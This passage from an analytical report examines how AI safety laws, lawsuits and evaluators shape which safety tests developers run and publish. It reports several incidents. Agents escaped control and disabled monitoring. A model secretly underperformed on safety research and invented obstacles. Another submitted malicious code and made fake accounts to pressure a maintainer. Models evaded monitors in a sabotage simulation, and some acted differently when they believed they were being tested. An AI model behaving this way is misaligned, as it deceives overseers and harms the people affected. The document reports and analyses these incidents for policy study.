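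California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI under older laws on November 16. His office had announced an investigation and, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), served the company with a subpoena in late September. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

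Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while deliberately removing safeguards from the models, missing signs that they had escaped, and breaking its internal policies. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

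Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number Bonta repeated at a press conference (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint also uses OpenAI's published finding that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring. Withholding the count would carry its own risk, because Bonta also treats OpenAI's alleged refusal to describe all the incidents as misconduct. A lawyer at another developer might still conclude that it is better to count fewer incidents. It would be safer for a company to avoid broad reassurances about how it runs its tests unless someone has checked that they are true.

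### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed extensive amendments on March 27, 2026.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed would have required developers to record specific tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the tests. Governor Hochul complained that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law. New York now also identifies large developers by their revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

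Developers in New York will choose their own tests, publish a framework and summaries of their assessments, and face penalties for false statements, much as in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so it could require more detail about tests without new legislation.

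Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

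An auditor can catch a company that claims to have run a test and didn't, which makes it harder to satisfy the law with paperwork alone. But an auditor who checks compliance with a company's own framework can say little about a test that the framework doesn't include. The audit could even strengthen the company's incentive to promise less, because the company is more likely to get caught breaking a promise.

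### Open-ended testing under the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. Developers that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

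The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is probably why Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which the thresholds in its voluntary policy leave out.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lets signatories choose their evaluation methods, such as benchmarks, red teaming or trials with human participants. But it often expects those methods to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories must also run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what a model can do. They can't avoid this duty by leaving open-ended testing out of their frameworks, as a developer could in California.

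The code also asks for scientific rigour, including results that others can reproduce, which open-ended work often doesn't produce. If three virologists spent a week trying whatever they liked with a model, this would meet the demand for open-ended testing much better than the demand for reproducibility. A developer could meet both demands by letting the virologists explore first and then turning what they find into a repeatable test. A developer short of time might instead write a protocol for the open-ended work that leaves the testers little freedom.

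Signatories must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. One applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The other applies if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, which depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. Benchmark scores can therefore help exempt a developer from outside testing that might have found problems the benchmarks missed.

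According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards, including external evaluations, before releasing it. The public gets at most a summary. A developer can therefore be franker in the report than in a system card, but it also keeps a copy, which an American plaintiff who learns of the report could request in discovery.

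The penalties are much heavier than in California. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. According to the timetable in Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the rules became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for older ones in August 2027. No fines under these rules appear to be public.

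The Commission said that during the code's first year it would treat signatories that had not yet fully carried out their commitments as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. That period ended in August 2026. The Commission can still take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

On paper, the European rules do the most to encourage informative testing, because they require developers to do open-ended testing and usually to involve outside evaluators. How well the rules work depends on the AI Office, whose staff would have to judge whether that testing was a serious attempt to find danger. This is much harder than checking whether a developer ran a benchmark.

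### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas tried to reward companies for testing and reviewing their AI systems. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or crime, or unlawfully discriminating against people. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through testing, including red teaming. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

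The defence in the Texas law rewards testing rather than strategic ignorance, since a company that looks for a problem and finds it is better off than one whose users find it first. The defence will seldom matter in practice, because the law requires intent, such as an intent to encourage suicide, and a company can rarely discover its own intent by testing. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The defence also doesn't bind a jury in a negligence or product liability case, where the same test report could still help the injured person.

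Colorado's 2024 act would have gone further, because it covered unintentional discrimination too. It required developers and users of AI systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company would have had a defence if it discovered and corrected the violation through user feedback, red teaming or internal review, and was following NIST's risk management framework or an equivalent standard.

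The first condition rewards a company for finding and fixing a problem. The second, following the NIST framework, could reward paperwork, because the framework describes how an organisation should manage risk but lets it choose the tests. A small company that ran one excellent test and fixed the fault it found, but had never set up the recommended procedures, would have had no defence.

Nobody has been able to use Colorado's defence because the act containing it never took effect. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department sided with xAI. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027, that focuses on telling people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them.

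### When courts accept procedures as compliance

Defences based on recognised standards rest on the assumption that a company with the right procedures is probably behaving well. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career questioning that assumption in employment law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but didn't make clear how they should comply. In her account, personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, complaint procedures and training, which other employers copied. When workers sued, employers presented these procedures as evidence of fairness. Judges increasingly accepted them, and in time the procedures employers had devised became part of what the law required.

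Edelman called it symbolic compliance when an employer's procedures looked like obedience to the law whether or not they reduced discrimination. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and four colleagues examined a representative sample of 1,024 federal civil rights decisions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to infer that an employer was fair because it had such procedures, without checking whether they worked. This was most common when the plaintiffs had little power. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims that depends partly on having taken reasonable steps to prevent and correct harassment. Employers usually try to show this with a policy and a complaint procedure.

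*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) covers 708 private workplaces over about three decades. Its results suggest that diversity training, though popular, did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for progress worked considerably better. So a judge who gave credit for any diversity programme would often have credited one that did little. But because some procedures had real effects, it would also be wrong to dismiss them all as symbolic.

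Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan are more hopeful about unclear law in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which draws on interviews with corporate privacy officers in five countries. They found that broad legal standards, combined with an active regulator, could give privacy officers more influence inside their companies and lead to stronger protection than detailed rules did. Their evidence is weakened by privacy officers' professional interest in saying that their work matters. Edelman's court study leaves out most disputes, which never produce a judicial opinion, and judges may sometimes have deferred to procedures that deserved it.

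SB 53 follows part of the pattern Edelman described. The legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, and then made them compulsory. The law also requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so the industry's own habits can help define compliance. If Edelman is right, judges in negligence cases will gradually come to treat having a framework and running its tests as proof of reasonable care.

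That hasn't happened yet, and older liability cases weigh against it. The courts in *Borel* and *The T.J. Hooper* held companies liable even though they had followed industry custom. Bonta's suit against OpenAI also concerns whether the company followed its safety policies, not just whether it had them. The risk of deference is probably greatest for technical tests that a judge can't easily evaluate. Few judges could tell that a benchmark had stopped measuring anything useful, though most could recognize a complaint procedure as a sham if nobody ever answered the complaints.

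### What Meta and TikTok told European regulators

Social media offers a rare chance to compare a company's compliance documents with its private data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, including risks to children. Lawsuits in the United States have made many of the same companies' internal documents public.

*Measuring Risk*, a study by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found a consistent gap between Meta's and TikTok's public claims about safety and the data they collected internally on risks and on how well their safeguards worked. The institute's March 2026 press release, *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design*, gives examples. Often fewer than 2% of minors used safety tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders. Meta had correctly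 predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't turn on optional reminders. In 2023, Meta found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months, and that 22% of these recommendations led to a follow request.

A platform can truthfully tell a regulator that it offers teenagers reminders to take a break, and can easily prove it. This evidence is defensible, but the share of teenagers who use the reminders is far more informative about whether the reminders protect them. An AI developer could similarly list a safeguard in its published summary without reporting how often users get past it.

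The comparison is limited because plaintiffs' lawyers selected many of the internal documents for being damaging, so they don't represent everything the companies knew. Figures from American lawsuits may also describe different users or years from those in a European assessment. Platforms can remove confidential information from the published version of an assessment, so the Commission may have seen data that the researchers did not. It is also unclear why two documents differ. A lawyer may have removed an awkward number, or the employees who wrote the assessment may never have received it.

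Even with these limits, the study is better evidence about compliance documents than the documents alone could be. It depended on discovery in American litigation. The mandatory assessments didn't reveal these figures, even though the European law is meant to make platforms examine such risks. A legislator who relies on developers' summaries of their own tests will probably miss similar things unless someone can inspect the underlying records.

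### xAI's challenge to compelled disclosure

A constitutional lawsuit could weaken American disclosure laws. On December 29, 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that California is discriminating against its views. It also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague and destroys the value of its trade secrets.

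The trial court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (July 2026) explains that the outcome depends largely on how strictly the appeals court examines the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws that compel speech survive. The trial court applied an intermediate standard, and California wants a more lenient one. A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, while a ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less.

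Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, expects California to win. His organisation filed a brief opposing xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. It also represents the advocacy groups that sued two SpaceX subsidiaries and four other AI developers in November, so he isn't a neutral observer. He worries that even unsuccessful suits could do harm if courts keep suspending disclosure laws while the cases are pending.

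*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), an earlier case in the same appeals court, is more directly relevant to safety testing. It concerned a California law that required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions about harmful content. A developer could make a similar argument against having to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. California could answer that SB 53 concerns what a product can do, not which ideas are harmful, and that the developer decides how to assess the danger.

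Courts have generally been more willing to let governments require disclosure of plain facts than of opinions. A legislator who wants a disclosure law to survive a court challenge might therefore require test scores but not the developer's judgment of how dangerous the model is. Scores are already the easiest results for a developer to defend, and a reader can often learn little about the danger from scores alone.

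## What system cards show about the choice of evaluations

Developers still choose most of their own tests under the new laws, and their system cards describe the tests they ran. A company that chose tests mainly to defend itself in court would favour standard methods with clear pass marks, keep any test that gave reassuring results, and publish little that a plaintiff could quote. Anthropic and OpenAI do some of this, but they also publish a good deal that a cautious lawyer would advise them to leave out.

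### Tests for four dangers

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations and Fable 5.1, a more restricted version of the same model, to the public. The table shows how Anthropic handled four kinds of danger.

| Danger | Fixed tests | More open-ended tests | Threshold set beforehand | Outcome at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Virology questions; design of RNA and viral shells | Expert red teaming; a team exercise | Scores for the fixed tests, words for the final decision | Extra limits on biology requests |
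| Cyberattack | Building attacks on known software flaws | Outside testers trying to beat the safeguards | Two tiers defined in words | Fable blocks many hacking requests |
| Loss of control | Past engineering problems; simulated sabotage | Automated audits; staff's own use of the model | Mostly words, with a mark of 85% on one test | Anthropic rated the risk low |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Single harmful requests in seven languages | Simulated users who push over several turns | No pass mark given for single requests | Safety instructions in the consumer app |

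Mythos 5.1 passed most of the numerical marks in biology. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about obtaining a virus, above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. It scored 58% on the SecureBio virology questions that OpenAI also uses. Anthropic's mark for those questions was the experts' average, which is lower than OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly able to help a novice make a known weapon, as OpenAI does with Astra.

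A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold has no score, and Anthropic relied mostly on expert opinion when it decided that Mythos 5.1 couldn't do this. Biologists gave the model a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero. In another exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

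An opposing lawyer could easily attack this evidence, since three chemists who disagree that much prove very little. Most participants also used an earlier variant of the model, whose weaknesses Anthropic suspects were somewhat worse than the released model's. But Anthropic could learn things from the experts that it couldn't learn from the fixed tests, such as that the model presents optimistic plans until someone challenges them. Relying on the experts was also convenient, because their opinions supported a lower rating than most of the scores did.

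The cyber tests are much easier to defend. In one, the model gets 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and a program checks how far each attack succeeds. Mythos 5.1 took full control in 222 of 410 runs. It also built working attacks on an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for its predecessor, so that test will be of little use for measuring the next model. Anthropic has dropped another cyber test that its models had saturated.

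Cyber results have also affected what companies release. On most interfaces, Fable passes flagged requests to an older model, and Anthropic concluded that Fable gives no more help with hacking than that model does. Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public earlier in 2026 because it could have given attackers unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. Constellation Research reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI offered Astra, its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, to selected customers first. A fixed test can therefore be both defensible and informative, at least until models saturate it.

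Loss of control is harder to test. Anthropic didn't run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores. It relied mainly on its staff's experience that the model couldn't replace them. It also used CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of real engineering problems the company has had. Anthropic redacted many of its measures of how much AI speeds up its research, and it quoted no examples of the model's shortcomings at work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the three models in that family, treating all of them as "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity but none as "High" in AI self-improvement.

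Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1, without added instructions, gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests from ordinary users, down from 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1's rate rose to 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic uses in its consumer app. The last figure would be the easiest to defend legally, but Anthropic published all three and explained that most of the decline involved illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to name a dose to inject but described how to make injecting safer, which some doctors would approve of.

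The system card has 4 pages on users' mental health and about 27 on the welfare of the model. Legal caution might explain the length of the mental health section, since people are suing AI companies over suicides, but it can't explain the length of the welfare section, because nobody can sue on behalf of a model. Staff may write most about what interests them.

OpenAI's tests for vulnerable users offer better evidence about the effect of lawsuits. The Raines built part of their case on a harder set of test conversations, on which GPT-4o scored far worse than on the older single-message tests. OpenAI was still using harder tests of this kind in its GPT-5.2 system card, published that December, because models had nearly saturated the standard ones. It had built the harder tests around cases its models handled badly, and warned that the error rates didn't represent average use. It has since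 said that Astra does better than its predecessor on difficult requests from real use and human red teaming, including cases where the danger comes from the context. The lawsuit may have encouraged the warning about error rates, but it didn't make OpenAI abandon the tests.

### Thresholds that a company can interpret

A threshold set in advance should make a bad result harder to explain away. Mythos 5.1, with its refusals removed, scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models seemed to have saturated the test and because the test measured influence on simulated people. The objection about simulated people is fair, but it applied just as much before the test was run.

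Anthropic also discounts a reassuring result. In one test, a model has to design pieces of DNA that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten viruses, below even the "low concern" level. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the results show much about whether the designs would work, whereas a company that chose its tests for their value in court would have kept it.

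Sometimes a threshold is a clear number, but it is hard to measure whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 stayed below its threshold for automated research, partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated the next model, Mythos 5.2, as crossing the threshold. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the company's conclusion depends on how much uncertainty it will accept.

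Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stays below the threshold for new biological weapons, but he wants to know what result would have crossed it. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the work that teams did with it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could commit in advance to a limit on either measure, but it would then lose the freedom to weigh all the evidence together, and a plaintiff could more easily show that it had broken its own rule.

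xAI has set a numerical limit, but a very loose one. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 accepted a model for release if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they don't believe. xAI could easily prove that a model met this limit, but a model that lies 45% of the time would also meet it. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, asked instead whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. That wording makes the answer depend partly on what other companies have released, because a dangerous ability is no longer unique once a competitor's model has it.

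Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the levels it considers dangerous, so that it has time to investigate. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google concluded after further tests that the model had not reached the dangerous level. An early alert lets staff act on a worrying result without first having to declare the model dangerous.

### What transparency scores measure

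In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the best-known scoring of developers' openness, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies a score out of 100. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the companies and questions had changed. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

A company can score low without hiding its safety results, because the index covers many other topics. The first 18 questions are about training data, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic 3 points for them. For 11 of the 15 points it missed, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. That answer suggests a concern about competitors, but authors were also suing Anthropic over its training data, so its lawyers would probably have advised against disclosure too.

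The index can also give developers credit for admitting ignorance. One question asks how a developer's data workers are paid and protected, and Stanford CRFM would give the point to a developer that said it didn't know. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure candour. But if the same rule applied to safety tests, a company that had never looked for a danger could score as well as one that had looked and published what it found.

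STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with the quality of chemical and biological evaluations. Developers who follow it report which threat a test relates to, how they scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how people did on the same task, and how the results affected their conclusion.

Anthropic gives much of this information for its test of RNA design. Each model made eight attempts, with two hours of computing and a limit of one million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Anthropic compared the results with those of 57 people, whom the test's designers had told to spend two to three hours. An outsider can see a possible weakness from these details, since the model might have scored higher with a larger limit.

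A standard like STREAM applies only to the tests a developer reports. It may also favour fixed tests, because a company can describe a benchmark completely but can't easily explain how a virologist judged an answer alarming. If regulators gave credit for complete reports, developers would have another reason to prefer benchmarks to open-ended testing.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, and that no company has made public claims covering all the important questions. Ajeya Cotra works for METR, which investigates such risks.

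Vague claims protect a company in court, but Cotra thinks developers' claims are vague mainly because the science is new. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a test only because it was trained to. If she is right, developers would make vague claims even if nobody could sue them.

Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' claims. She thinks investigators should first produce much more evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them, and then publish as much of it as they can. This would also help companies, which she says learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents because sharing details with a competitor in private is socially and legally difficult. She says system cards rarely give enough detail to copy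 a method. Public evidence would also let scientists judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. Her proposal would bring METR more work but also expose it to more criticism.

Her complaint fits loss of control much better than hacking, where an outsider can rerun a public benchmark. Outsiders can't always check even a precise claim on their own. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, but CoBench uses Anthropic's private code and messages, so nobody outside the company can run it without its help.

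A developer that followed Cotra's advice would take on more legal risk, because a plaintiff's expert could look for a different interpretation of the published evidence. Publishing only a summary lets the developer control how readers interpret the results. Lawyers would therefore have a reason to resist publishing the evidence even if the researchers were confident in their conclusion.

### Damaging findings that developers published

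On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. In matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when similar work was framed as capabilities research. Its outputs didn't disclose the underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

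OpenAI linked the behaviour to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, but did not find the exact cause. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. California's attorney general was already investigating how OpenAI supervised its agents, and he sued twelve days later. A defence lawyer would have been very unlikely to recommend announcing that week that the monitors had missed something.

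This is a strong counterexample to the idea that lawyers control what developers publish. It is weaker evidence about what they publish about dangers to the public, because a model that secretly does poor safety research mostly harms OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had its own reason to investigate, and there was no injured user who could sue.

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* in October 2026. During a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic could have used these conditions as an excuse, but it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

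Anthropic had less to lose by publishing than this might suggest, because the institute already knew what had happened and published its own investigation. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors could have sued if it had hidden a serious incident, so the law may have encouraged openness. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

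In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this meant over a million people. A plaintiff can use that number to show that OpenAI knew how common the problem was. But the post also included evidence that OpenAI's newest model handled such conversations better, which may help its defence.

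### Written arguments for safety

OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now uses safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Writing a safety case can make people look for danger, because gaps in the evidence are easier to see once the argument is written down. It can also turn into advocacy, because the writers know which conclusion they are supposed to reach. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an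 aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

Anthropic's risk reports already contain an argument of this kind about sabotage by its models. It includes the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. A result from Mythos 5.1 tested this claim. The model did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview in a simulation where a model must complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic had to respond to this result because it had written the claim down, which is an advantage of the format.

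Anthropic replied that its monitoring had also improved. Against the newer monitor, Mythos 5.1 completed the task undetected 22% of the time when it answered without a reasoning step and 13.9% of the time with one. Against the older monitor, Mythos Preview's rate was 15% either way. Anthropic concluded that the new model wasn't significantly more able to undermine its oversight. This is a sensible comparison, but Anthropic didn't say what rate would be too high. Without a limit, each model in a series could be slightly better at evading the monitor than the last and still pass.

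In August 2026, Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. A lawyer arguing Anthropic's case would have defended the lower rating, but a cautious lawyer might also have suggested the change, since another incident would have made "very low" look foolish.

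Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its continued development of AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the company can do good with its position. A lawyer thinking about a jury would probably have preferred to leave that out, because after an accident it would read as an admission that the company had considered the danger and decided to accept it.

Safety cases are more likely to lead to real investigation if the company assigns someone to attack them. Anthropic showed the redacted parts of its April 2026 risk report to an internal Stress-Testing Team, planned to show them to some outside reviewers, and asked for comments on whether the redactions were appropriate. A written objection can help a plaintiff if the company doesn't answer it, but if the company answers it well, the exchange becomes some of the best evidence that it took care.

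### Other explanations for the choice of tests

Most of the numbers in system cards come from fixed tests, and studies with people tend to be small. Legal caution is one possible explanation, but there are several others, and they lead to different predictions.

If developers leave out tests because of cost, they will skip expensive ones whether or not the results could hurt them. Anthropic says it may leave out trials with human users for models that don't push the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. A company acting out of legal caution would also skip a cheap test if the result might look bad.

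Release schedules may matter more than money. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026 and Astra eight weeks later, on September 3. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also took eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. Anthropic left ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and its successor, released on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If time is the problem, companies should finish slow work after a release rather than drop it. This happened with model cards in 2025, when Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's release and xAI took about six weeks for Grok 4. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would have had the model card ready on release day.

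Competition gives developers a reason to advertise abilities that a plaintiff could use against them in court. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 has "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". That claim attracts security companies, but it would also help someone sue Anthropic if a criminal had used the model to attack their systems. Competition could also lead a company to cut its tests short when a rival is about to launch, as the Raines say OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

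A company protecting trade secrets would withhold whatever competitors could use, even if it had no value in court. Anthropic's redactions about the speed of its research fit this pattern well, because a competitor would learn a lot from those figures, while an injured user could do little with them. Anthropic did report that its model had become worse at handling harmful requests, which is useful to plaintiffs but not to competitors.

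A developer worried about helping attackers would publish its conclusion and withhold the details. Legal caution would more often lead it to publish a detailed method, as evidence that it took care, and withhold a bad conclusion, which would show that it knew of the risk. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 may be able to help people make known biological weapons, but it gives only ratings for the attack scenarios that its experts developed with the model. That is consistent with concern about attackers.

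If the methods are immature, evaluators who have little to fear from product lawsuits should be just as hesitant as developers. METR doesn't sell the models it tests, yet it wrote only that Mythos 5.1 is "likely unable" to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and it hedged its reasons with words such as "tentatively" and "suspect". Legal caution therefore isn't needed to explain Anthropic's hesitant language on the same question.

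Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a deadline may leave time for only one more test, and a lawyer's preference may then decide which one.

The effect of legal caution should be easiest to see in research on how chatbots affect their users, because cost, secrecy and immature methods explain less of developers' choices there. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, released by researchers from MIT and OpenAI in March 2025, before the Raines sued OpenAI, reports a four-week trial with 981 people. It found that people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The legal explanation would be more plausible if OpenAI stopped running such trials once the lawsuits began, and less plausible if it ran more of them. System cards can't settle the question because they don't list the studies that staff proposed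 and the company turned down.

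## Outside testers and tests that carry legal risk themselves

An outside evaluator with access to a company's records may see proposals and results that never reach a system card, and may try things that the company's own staff didn't think of. Both make outsiders useful but can also add to the company's legal exposure.

### When an outsider finds the danger

Suppose the chatbot company asks a nonprofit to test long conversations before release, and the nonprofit finds the dangerous painkiller advice. The company now has actual knowledge of the fault, as it would if its own red-teamer had found it. But the nonprofit also has the prompts, the transcripts and its staff's emails about them, and the company can't delete those records or tone them down. An injured user can subpoena them, and a nondisclosure agreement won't normally let the nonprofit refuse, though a judge can limit who sees trade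 secrets. The company will also struggle to keep the finding privileged unless the nonprofit was helping the company's lawyers give legal advice.

A jury may find an outsider more believable than either side's paid expert. METR, the research organisation that most often examines frontier models, takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and computing credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But an independent evaluator's report can be harder to use in court than an employee's message. It usually doesn't count as the company's own statement, so the injured user might need someone from the nonprofit to testify that the fault existed.

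The same credibility helps the company if it fixes the fault and the nonprofit confirms the repair, because a confirmed repair is better evidence of care than any test the company ran alone.

Information can also leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they got nothing sensitive. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

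### Access, scope and approval

The contract between a developer and an evaluator largely determines what the evaluator can learn and what the public hears about it. METR has worked under quite different terms in 2026.

| Work | What METR received | What the company could do to METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, a "railfree" version, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Review it and refuse approval |
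| Pilot study of four companies, February and March | Their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI | Redact private information, or withdraw before approving any disclosure |
| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redact private information, which METR could reveal it had done |

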